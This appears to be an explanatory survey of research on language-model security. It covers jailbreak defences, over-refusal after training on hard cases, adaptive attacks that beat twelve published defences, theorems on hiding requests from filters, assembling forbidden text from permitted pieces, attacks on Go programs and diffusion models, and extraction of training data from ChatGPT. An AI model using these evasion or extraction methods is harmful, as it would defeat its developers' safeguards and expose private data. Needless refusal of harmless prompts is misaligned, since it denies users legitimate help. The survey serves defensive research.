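In OpenAI's published example, a user sends the o1 model a request in a simple cipher and tells it not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the attempt to get round the policy and refuses. This directly addresses mismatched generalisation, because the model can apply the rule using the same ability that lets it read the cipher.

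OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google, while also refusing fewer harmless requests. This suggests that better training can reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI also reported strong generalisation to unfamiliar situations, but gave no figures in its announcement.

The test was easier than a real attack in one respect. *On Deliberative Alignment*, by thezvi, pointed out that the jailbreaks were designed against models that did not reason in this way. Attackers soon adjusted. The Decoder reported that the jailbreaker Pliny got forbidden content from o1 pro even after the model had reasoned about the request and rejected it.

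More recent tests on open models also show incomplete generalisation. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, attacked gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment. One known technique succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and combinations of known techniques succeeded in up to five. They conclude that the model had learned to handle the techniques separately but not together. However, they tested only 70 requests and reported a separate result for just one of the three techniques, so one of the other two may account for most of the combinations' success.

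Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, looked for the source of the remaining failures by training small open models on the safety reasoning of larger ones and drawing eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The activations for unsafe answers were also closer to those of the model before this training, which suggests that the old behaviour had survived it. Choosing the answer least like the earlier model's reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, but it also lowered mathematics scores by 7.6% and general knowledge scores by 11.4%.

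Reasoning can still help models resist attacks that their training did not cover. Wang et al. found in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* that training on plain refusals led models to rely on superficial shortcuts. Models trained to reason from safety guidelines resisted unfamiliar attacks significantly better.

### Training on hard cases

Developers can also look for the prompts a model handles worst and train it on those. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, gave two small Llama models 5,000 jailbreak prompts and sampled 64 answers to each prompt. They kept the prompts that succeeded sometimes but not always, about 2,400 for each model. They then fine-tuned each model on the half that had succeeded most often, training it to imitate one of its own safe answers to each prompt.

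Attack success fell sharply, but the models also began to refuse harmless requests, especially ones that looked like jailbreaks because they involved role play or hypothetical scenes. In a second version, Gupta and colleagues alternated the hard cases with harmless prompts of this kind, paired with helpful replies. The results for the larger model, Llama 3 8B, were:

| Training | Attack success | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
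|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hard cases only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hard cases and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Training only on hard cases makes a model much less useful in a product where most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the rest are harmless questions. Over 1,000 requests, the original model would needlessly refuse about 45, and the model trained only on hard cases about 320. The extra training would prevent 0.094 harmful answers on average, or one for every nearly 3,000 extra needless refusals. A company might accept that many refusals to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent a rude joke.

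The choice of training data caused most of the refusals. When the researchers gave the model the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary harmless prompts, refusals of plain harmless prompts hardly changed. The model had learned to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, which is another narrow substitute for the rule.

The safety gains held on two other collections of harmful prompts, with attack success below 1% on both after training on hard cases alone. Those collections contained plain harmful requests and jailbreaks of a broadly similar style, so the results are weak evidence about new kinds of attack. Extending safety across languages is a harder test. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained smaller models to imitate a larger model's refusals, and jailbreaks became more successful against all of them, by up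 to 16.6 percentage points. In languages absent from the training data, some models became safer and others less safe. Removing refusals of borderline requests from the training data reduced the loss of safety and in some cases reversed it, but the models still lost some mathematical ability.

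## The view that no filter can be complete against an adaptive attacker

Developers can train a model only on attacks that somebody has already tried or thought of. An adaptive attacker studies the finished defence and then tries something else. The fourth view holds that language models are hard to secure for this reason, and that they would remain so even if people could interpret every weight and safety training taught exactly the right rule, because the attacker needs only one input that the defence handles wrongly.

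### Finding one hole and closing them all

This imbalance is older than language models. The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), illustrated it with Windows 2000, a program that people wrote line by line. Suppose it has a million bugs, and a tester comes across any particular one once in a billion hours on average. An attacker who can spare 1,000 hours a year finds about

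1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1

bug a year. A defender with a government's resources and 10 million hours of testing finds about 10,000. That is still only 1% of the bugs, so the defender has probably missed the one the attacker found, despite working 10,000 times as hard. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from his own rates, but the attacker has the advantage either way.)

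Anderson also lists ways around this problem. One repair may remove many bugs at once, or designers may make the part that security depends on small enough that they can find all its bugs. In language models, the deeper refusals of Qi and colleagues resemble the first approach, since they helped against several kinds of attack, and CaMeL's short list of permissions resembles the second.

### Twelve defences under attack

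In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. When the researchers adapted known attack methods to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% against most of them.

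Defences of every type they tried failed. Two defences that add markings or reminders to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of prompt injections, but they let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method aimed at jailbreaks, failed every time. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant of four separate detectors. A defence called MELON depends partly on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it, so keeping the check secret had added very little protection.

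Most of these attacks came from automated search, but people did better. Over 500 people took part in an online contest against some of the same defences. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them.

The earlier evaluations went wrong because they mostly reused fixed collections of known attacks. A filter that blocked only 1,000 published jailbreaks would get a perfect score when tested on those prompts, but it would stop no other attack. Real defences generalise better, but many were designed using known attacks, so a test on similar attacks is weak evidence of how they will handle a new one. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. Researchers who study image classifiers had found the same problem years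 before.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and when attacking detectors they could see how confident the detector was, which an ordinary customer usually can't. Three of the four detectors were small classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

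### A theorem about weaker filters

Twelve broken defences can't show that a thirteenth will break. A theorem by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, does apply to filters nobody has built yet. One of its authors is Shafi Goldwasser, who also worked on the undetectable backdoors of 2022. It has four premises:

1. A filter reads each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to a model that will answer some harmful requests. The filter's builders could query the model, but the filter cannot see inside it.
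2. The filter has to let through nearly all ordinary harmless prompts, and there are a great many different ones.
3. The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, the solver squares a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed up the work. The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know the two prime factors of *n*.

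A small example shows how much work the shortcut saves. The solver starts with 2 and squares it a million times, keeping the remainder after division by 253 each time. The result is the remainder when 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000 is divided by 253. Someone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by 10 × 22, or 220. The remainder is 56, and computing 2^56 takes seven multiplications. Both methods give 163. Real puzzles replace 253 with a number *n* that has hundreds of digits, so that solvers can't find the factors. Their security depends on the assumption that the squaring has no other shortcut. A large quantum computer would defeat this version, but newer versions are based on lattice problems that may resist such a computer.

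In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and makes the puzzle look like a string of random digits. The attacker then feeds these digits to a program that writes ordinary prompts, in place of the random digits it would normally use to choose among likely words. The resulting prompt looks ordinary, but the model can recover the digits, do the squaring and answer the hidden request. A filter that doesn't have time to do the squaring cannot distinguish the puzzle from real randomness, so it blocks disguised and harmless prompts at almost the same rate. To block 99% of the disguised prompts, it would have to block about 99% of the harmless ones too.

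A filter on the model's answers has more information, since it sees both the request and the reply. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem for such filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the theorem applies only when detecting the harm in an answer takes more computation than the filter can do. Their example is a complicated business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. When harm is easy to detect, as in plain instructions for a weapon, an output filter is easy to build and the theorem does not apply.

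### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that for any large enough supply of harmless prompts, there *exists* a model that no filter faster than the model itself can protect. The model in the proof has a special mode for recovering the digits and solving the puzzle, and no developer has a reason to build one like it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further than the proof when it reported that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

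Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body that isn't allowed to inspect a model needs a filter that works on any model. This argument is good for regulators but weaker for a company filtering its own model. They also point out that weaknesses that seemed contrived in theory have appeared in practice before. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, gives the example of a flaw in Ethereum blockchain contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016.

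There is some evidence that the gap in power between filter and model matters for real systems. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts past two small open filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts, and between 66% and 88% once they were disguised with simple encodings. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts, and disguising them made much less difference. These filters are tiny compared with a leading model, and a better one could learn to catch prompts disguised with simple encodings. The theorem implies only that some disguise would still work as long as the filter is much weaker than the model.

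The argument does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. The 2025 version raises two difficulties with such a filter. Somebody would have to make sure it behaved well, and a developer with a trustworthy model of that strength could use it instead of the original. Neither difficulty proves that such a filter is impossible. A filter has a narrower job than a chatbot, and an attacker has to get past both with the same prompt, though Nasr and colleagues did so even against several detectors combined.

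The theorem also does not cover a detector that reads the model's activations. Such a detector can be small and still benefit from the model's computation, because a hidden request may be visible in the activations once the model has unlocked it. Greg Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the work began with the question of whether someone can align language models from outside "without understanding how they work inside". The proof shows that filters meeting its premises cannot do this, partly because they have no access to the model's internals. To that extent, it supports the case for interpretability.

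The paper concludes that intelligence and judgement have to sit in the same system. It adds that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. This second claim goes further than the theorem, because the proof compares the running times of a filter and a model, not research budgets.

### Rules that no program can apply exactly

Even unlimited computing power would not be enough to enforce some rules perfectly. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that could produce any finite text. They prove that a perfect guard, which blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one, exists exactly when the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some program can always work out, in a finite time, whether a text breaks it.

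An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would delete the user's files. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about whole numbers and delete everything if it finds one. Classifying this program correctly would require settling the conjecture. For a rule like this, any guard that stops every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

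Amer and colleagues are careful about how little this implies for a deployed product. Every real model has a limit on the length of its answers, so the forbidden ones form a finite list, and a perfect guard exists in principle even if nobody can construct it. The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a guard errs in ordinary use. But a low average error is no protection against an attacker who picks the inputs. If a share α of uses come from attackers, who get a forbidden answer with probability σ, and each such answer does damage of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least

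α × σ × λ.

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of attacks succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $50 per use, however rarely the filter errs on everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore advise that rules set a tolerated error rate against a stated kind of attacker, instead of demanding that a model never produce something.

They also show that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly if the rule forbids particular actions and the monitor sees every action before it happens and can stop it. CaMeL's permissions work on this principle.

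### Harm assembled from permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that even if a filter judged every answer correctly, an attacker could still get a forbidden text by asking for permitted pieces of it in separate conversations and putting them together. They credit Isaac Asimov with an early version of the idea. In one of his novels, robots forbidden to harm people each carry out an innocent-looking step, and the steps add up to a poisoning.

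The bookshop's chatbot, which must not say who the murderer is, has the same problem. It may tell one customer who inherits the house, another who misses the last train, and a third which characters appear in the final chapter. If all three customers are the same person, that person can combine the answers to identify the murderer. The filter was right to allow each answer, because none of them identifies the murderer on its own.

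In the extreme case, a model can leak any information through just two permitted answers, such as yes and no. Three replies can identify one of eight suspects, since 2^3 = 8. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 replies. The method works only if the model will process the forbidden text without displaying it and the filter allows the questions.

Glukhov and colleagues also show a limit on filters that check only the model's answer. If a text is forbidden, a coded version should be forbidden too whenever the reader can decode it. But such a filter has no information about which codes the reader has. Any text could be a coded form of any other, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything. This limit does not apply to filters that also check the request, as many deployed filters do. A ban on exact copies of memorised books has a similar weakness,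 since a copy with altered punctuation gets through.

As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, assembly is limited in practice because the attacker has to know what to ask for and how the pieces fit together. For example, any chatbot will supply the individual letters that make up a dangerous document, but someone who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the document. Assembly helps an attacker most when the pieces are hard to get and the plan is easy. An attacker may be able to use a second language model for some of the planning.

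The follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), measures how much a series of answers together reveals about a forbidden one. It describes a defence that keeps the total below a guaranteed limit by randomising some responses. As with differential privacy, this guarantee makes the model less useful, because randomness that withholds information from an attacker also makes the answers less helpful to everyone else.

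### One answer for two kinds of user

A filter may also fail because the text doesn't show how the information will be used. An explanation of a software flaw helps an administrator repair it and an intruder exploit it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need to know this, but it could also help someone who intends harm.

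Suppose 1,000 people send the same question, and ten of them mean harm. A filter that judges only the text can either refuse everyone, including the 990 who mean no harm, or answer everyone, including the ten who do. More computing power wouldn't change this, and neither would a perfect understanding of the model. Users can explain who they are and why they are asking, but an attacker can make up an explanation.

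Wybitul proposes that companies check users instead. Most material would stay open to everyone. Moderately risky topics would require proof of identity, which existing services can check for under $2 a person, and the riskiest would require something like a biosafety certificate. This would also make it harder to assemble harmful information from separate pieces, since the sensitive pieces would no longer be open to everyone. He estimates that requiring checks for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The drawbacks are that the company would hold a record linking people's names to their questions, and that legitimate researchers in some countries have no suitable certificate. The plan still needs a classifier to recognise the restricted topics, and attackers can try to fool that too.

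Wybitul's scheme was an untested proposal, but companies have since adopted a coarse version of it. Anthropic, for example, reserves Mythos 5 for vetted partners, which is a judgement about users as much as about text. The essay *AI safety is sometimes a model property* responds to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written that safety is not a property of models. It argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it or in the conditions of its use, so a blanket rule for either place is a mistake.

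### Costly rather than impossible

Security engineers usually reply that a defence doesn't have to be complete. Anyone could read a message encrypted with a 128-bit key by trying all the keys, but at a trillion tries a second this would take about 10 billion billion years. Glukhov and colleagues similarly conclude that forbidden answers are a security problem to manage with access controls and monitoring, rather than a machine-learning problem that a better classifier will solve.

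This is a fair answer to the impossibility theorems, which mostly show that an attack exists, but a weaker answer to the experiments. In cryptography, adding one bit to a key doubles the work of guessing it, while the defender's work hardly changes. Nobody knows of a similar way to make language models harder to attack. In the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues, even after vastly better safety training, the attacker needs to add only another paragraph to the prompt, though the right paragraph may be harder to find. Nasr and colleagues warn against mistaking a defence that takes a few days of computing to break for one that is as hard to break as cryptography.

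Still, a company that runs its own model can keep responding to attacks. It can close accounts, learn from failed attempts, repair weaknesses and change the filter while the attacker is still searching. Once the weights are public, it can no longer defend the copies that other people run. Even a quick repair comes too late for an answer the attacker already has. Measurements are needed to show how difficult it has become to attack hardened systems.

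Defenders used to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse, but this effect is now small in stronger models. Earlier research had found that complicated jailbreaks reduced a model's ability to do the task itself, so an attacker who got an answer got a poor one. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, but the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The losses were larger on tasks that needed reasoning than on recall of facts. The strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers caused almost no loss. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop treating degraded answers as part of the case that a model is safe.

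## Cases where one proposed cause is present without the other

Chat models are both unreadable and statistical, so their failures alone can't show which property causes them. Some other systems have only one of these properties. If people can read every number in a system and it still leaks data or is easy to fool, unreadable weights aren't necessary for that failure. Likewise, text prediction isn't necessary if a system that never predicts text is just as easy to fool.

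### A readable model that recites a phone number

The simplest text predictor counts words. Suppose its training text is four sentences, one of which contains an invented phone number:

- The bakery opens at nine.
- The library opens at ten.
- Call the bakery on 555-0142.
- Call the library on Monday.

For every two neighbouring words, a program records which words came next. If it ignores capital letters, the complete model is this table:

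| Last two words | Next words, seen once each |
|---|---|
| call the | bakery, library |
| the bakery | opens, on |
| the library | opens, on |
| bakery opens | at |
| library opens | at |
| opens at | nine, ten |
| bakery on | 555-0142 |
| library on | monday |

To write, this tiny model looks up the last two words and picks at random one of the words that followed them in its training text. Given "Call the", it produces the phone number with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1, or one time in four. Given "Call the bakery on", it produces the number every time. It can also write "The bakery opens at ten", which is false and appears nowhere in the training text. So a model doesn't have to be hard to read to memorise text, make things up, or leak a phone number to an attacker who chooses a better prompt or tries again.

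Readability does make the leak easy to repair. Anyone can search the table for digits, find the row that contains the number and delete it. After that, no prompt can produce the number, and reading the table confirms this.

But somebody has to decide which rows are sensitive. A bakery probably wants people to know its number, whereas the same digits after a private person's name would be a leak. A search for digits also misses secrets that contain none. If the last sentence of the example were about a clinic and came from a patient's diary, "Monday" would be medical information. Deleting every word that the program saw only once in its context would remove the phone number, but here it would also remove everything else, including the opening hours. Feldman's bird-watching learner had the same difficulty, because it couldn't tell which of its one-off examples would be useful.

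### A readable classifier that is easy to fool

The word-count model never refuses anything, so it cannot be jailbroken. A closer parallel to a jailbreak is an attack that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even the simplest classifiers are vulnerable to such attacks.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides according to whether the total is above or below zero. Each weight shows how much one input counts and in which direction. An attacker who moves every input slightly in the direction that raises the total changes it by

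(change per input) × (average size of a weight) × (number of inputs).

If an image has 10,000 pixels and the classifier's average weight is 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.01 shifts the classifier's total by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. If the classifier converts its total into a probability with the logistic function, a shift from −5 to +5 raises the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%. The change to each pixel is 1% of the range from black to white, which is hard to see.

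Random changes of the same size have far less effect because they mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, the total typically moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000, or 0.1. Someone who tested the classifier with random noise would conclude that it was very stable.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the altered ones. The alterations were a quarter of the brightness range, larger than in the sum above, but people could still read the digits.

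People know what each weight in this classifier does and can calculate exactly how far an attacker can move the total, so the classifier is not inscrutable in either sense. It is still weak, as the calculation confirms, because a weighted sum responds to every small change in its inputs whether or not anyone knows the weights.

Deep networks can learn to ignore small changes to their input. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained one on altered images, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. So the less readable system was easier to harden, although the test images were altered by the same method as the training images.

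They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were unusually non-linear in exactly the directions that attacks exploit. The argument still holds for linear classifiers, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) repeats it. It doesn't carry over directly to prompts, because an attacker has to replace a whole word and can't change it by 1%.

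### Superhuman Go programs

The best programs for the board game Go have unreadable networks but don't predict text. KataGo, the strongest one that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Its only legal moves were to place a stone or pass, like any player's, but it could also run KataGo's network on any position to see how KataGo would respond.

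The attacker loses to amateur Go players, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

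Searching longer before each move helps KataGo only a little. Researchers measure its search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before a move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

An earlier version of the attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a fixed rule against passing while the result could still change, and the old attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They found the ring attack by training a new attacker against KataGo with that rule in place.

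KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Games lost to a new attacker | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the ring attack | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and the defender | 81% | 512 |
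| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The attacker that beat the first defence used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that ring attacks also still worked, with one winning 65% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The attacker in the second row won only 4% at 4,096 visits, but a different one won 42% at 65,536. Training the attackers in the first two rows took about 5% of the computing power that went into the programs they beat.

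Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and that the defences made new attacks require more compute. However, they chose Go because it ought to be an easy case. An opponent has a limited set of legal moves, and a program doesn't have to trade ordinary strength for robustness. KataGo's only objective is also to win, so competing objectives can't explain its mistakes.

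The Go example therefore shows that a system can be easy to fool without predicting text or having any safety training. It doesn't completely rule out the statistical account, because KataGo also learned from examples and its network gives each possible next move a probability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself gets little training on positions that neither side would create, which resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described in chat models.

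The ring attack also shows that understanding a weakness may not be enough to fix it. People can describe this weakness in a sentence and easily teach a beginner to avoid it, and Wang and colleagues traced it to a few groups of units in one layer of the network. Still, nobody in these studies found a lasting fix.

Game-playing programs can be fragile even when people can read their strategies. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) attacked players of simple poker and other games by removing some of their legal moves. Some players were neural networks, and others were lookup tables that list a value for every move in every situation. Both kinds were brittle, and further training did not help them recover. However, removing an opponent's moves takes much more power than the Go attackers had, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary play.

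### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models predict text without generating it one token after another. They start with an answer consisting only of blanks. At each step, the model predicts every blank from the words on both sides, and the program fills in the predictions with the highest confidence scores. This repeats until no blanks remain. Researchers mostly study two open families, LLaDA and Dream, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini Diffusion is a product of this kind. If jailbreaks depended on writing from left to right, these models should resist them.

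There is some evidence that diffusion language models resist jailbreaks better than autoregressive ones. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a well-known automated attack on LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion model. It succeeded on 16% of requests, compared with about 50% in earlier tests on Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model. LLaDA's early drafts sometimes contained words of agreement, but later steps often replaced them with a refusal. He and colleagues suggest that each step multiplies the probability of an unsafe answer by some factor below 1. If the factor were 0.9, 32 steps would reduce an initial probability of 90% to about 3%.

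They then found a simple attack for which the factor stayed close to 1. It needs no access to the model's internals, and it succeeded on 86% of requests to LLaDA, 87% to LLaDA-1.5 and 33% to Dream. It also worked on five of the ten requests they tried on Gemini Diffusion. The test was very small, but it shows that a commercial diffusion model has the same kind of weakness.

The apparent resistance to older attacks may also partly reflect how it was measured. In He and colleagues' tests, an attack called PAIR succeeded on 18% of requests to LLaDA on one benchmark and 33% on the other. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) had reported 77.5% for the same attack on the same model. Differences in the requests, settings or judge could explain a gap that large, so it is unclear how much protection diffusion gives.

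Jeung and colleagues also repeated the test for shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues used on ordinary chat models. They compared LLaDA before and after safety training as it filled in harmful answers in three orders (left to right, by confidence and at random). Each time, the two versions differed strongly during the first few steps and much less afterwards. Refusals in these models are therefore shallow in time, whichever part of the answer the model fills in first. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found signs of refusal concentrated both in the early steps and at the beginning of the answer.

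Different training helps diffusion models resist jailbreaks, as it does ordinary models. Jeung and colleagues trained diffusion models to fill any blank in a harmful passage with an end marker. The success rate of one attack designed for diffusion models fell from over 80% to 1.3% on LLaDA and to zero on Dream, and PAIR's success rate on LLaDA fell to 12.3%. They also designed a new attack to test the defence harder, and it almost never succeeded.

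Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, argue that every known attack on these models either disguises the request at the start or interferes partway through. They built three detectors, each meant to catch attacks that the others miss. One compares the probabilities of refusing and complying words before the model has filled in any text. It ranked a plainly harmful request above a harmless one 86% to 90% of the time, but it did worse than chance on disguised requests. The other two flag unusually abrupt changes in the model's predictions during writing. No attack in their tests evaded all three and still produced harmful text. However, they varied the settings of existing attacks and did not design new ones to beat the detectors.

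### What diffusion models leak

Diffusion models also memorise. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data, including a collection of company emails. They gave each model the text preceding each of 3,000 email addresses and counted the addresses it had at least an even chance of reproducing within 10,000 tries. The count was 213 for the left-to-right model and 16 for the diffusion model.

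The number of steps makes a large difference. The diffusion model reproduced none of the addresses when it filled all the blanks at once. Suppose a model has memorised two names that fit a gap equally well, Tom Reed and Ann Wood. If it fills in both words at once, it chooses each independently, so it writes "Tom Reed" only a quarter of the time and sometimes writes "Tom Wood". If it fills in one word first and uses that to choose the other, it writes "Tom Reed" half the time. Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that more correct context never makes the right answer less likely. Left-to-right models are the extreme case because they write one token at a time, so left-to-right writing may well make leaks worse even though it doesn't cause them.

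Their comparison gave both models only the text before the address, which suits a left-to-right model. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, also supplied the text after it. Splitting the same amount of context between the two ends of a passage let them extract up to three times as many passages word for word. They also tested an attacker who has a copy of the training emails with the personal details blacked out. LLaDA restored 40.5% of the email addresses from such copies, while a left-to-right model of similar size recovered 35.9% from the preceding text alone. The left-to-right model did better than LLaDA when the attacker used it to rank candidate addresses by how well they fitted the text on both sides. All these models had just been fine-tuned on the emails for five passes, so the percentages are higher than one would expect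 for text from pretraining.

Models can leak training data without predicting text. Wang and Asokan cite earlier research in which image generators such as Stable Diffusion reproduced individual pictures from their training data.

### Whether unreadable weights follow from statistics

Some LessWrong contributors argue that the two causes are not independent, because any system that handles ambiguous material by weighing probabilities will end up as large tables of numbers that nobody can read.

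"How do I kill a child process?" is an ordinary question about computers, but no short list of rules about the words "kill" and "child" will reliably separate it from a threat. A program has to weigh many weak clues and accept a probable answer. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems out of hand-written rules, but these handled speech, images and everyday language badly, and statistical methods overtook them in the 1990s. If this argument is right, developers can't build a readable system that is as capable as a modern chat model.

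The word-count model is a counterexample to the strictest version, since it uses probabilities and anyone can read it. But it also shows how models become harder to read as they improve. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word contexts and about 3 × 10^23 five-word ones. Hardly any of the five-word contexts occur in the training text, and the program can't continue from a context that has no row in its table. A neural network avoids this problem by using the same weights for many contexts, so what it learned from one sentence helps with others like it. As a result, no weight belongs to a single sentence, and a developer who wants to remove a phone number has no row to delete.

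This makes the argument persuasive for current kinds of model, but it is weaker as a claim about every possible system, because the failure of hand-written rules doesn't rule out other readable approaches. For example, a learning program might sort what it learns into parts with known roles, even if there were a billion parts. Chat models don't work that way, and a system that does remains a hope.

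The two properties would have different effects even if they always occurred together in capable models. The word-count model leaked because it fitted its training text, and it was easy to repair because people could read it. A large network leaks for the same reason but is much harder to repair. The remedies can also be separate. Differential privacy limits what VaultGemma can leak even though nobody can read its weights, and reading a linear classifier's weights does not make it robust.

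| System | Readable? | Text predictor? | Can be fooled? | Leaks training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | Yes | Yes | Has no refusals to get round | Yes, until someone deletes the row |
| Linear classifier | Yes | No | Yes | Not tested here |
| KataGo | No | No | Yes | Learned from its own games, so has no private text |
| Diffusion language models | No | Yes, but not left to right | Yes | Yes |
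| Ordinary chat models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

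## Whether safety training removes memorised text or hides it

Anyone can read the word-count model's table to confirm that a phone number is gone, but developers can't check a chat model this way. When safety training stops a model from reciting a passage, it may have erased the passage from the weights or only made the model very unlikely to produce it in an ordinary conversation. The outputs look the same either way, but a hidden passage can come back if somebody prompts the model differently or trains it further.

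Researchers can separate the two only with passages that they know the model memorised. Experiments of this kind since 2023 mostly point to hiding.

### Training text from ChatGPT

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues tried a standard extraction method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. They prompted it with short random snippets until it had written 50 million tokens, and searched nine terabytes of web text for exact matches to its output at least 50 tokens long. Only 0.02% of the model's tokens were part of a match. The figure was at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. Even a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 0.031%.

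They then gave ChatGPT a repetitive task that it eventually stopped doing. Most of what it wrote next was nonsense, but some of it was training text. For $200 they extracted over 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels, whole poems and the abstract of an article in *Nature*. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details. In the version published in 2025, Nasr and colleagues report that this attack made the model produce training text 150 times as often as the standard method did, which would be about 3% of its output. The attack extracted much less from other models, including only 23 passages from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for $113.

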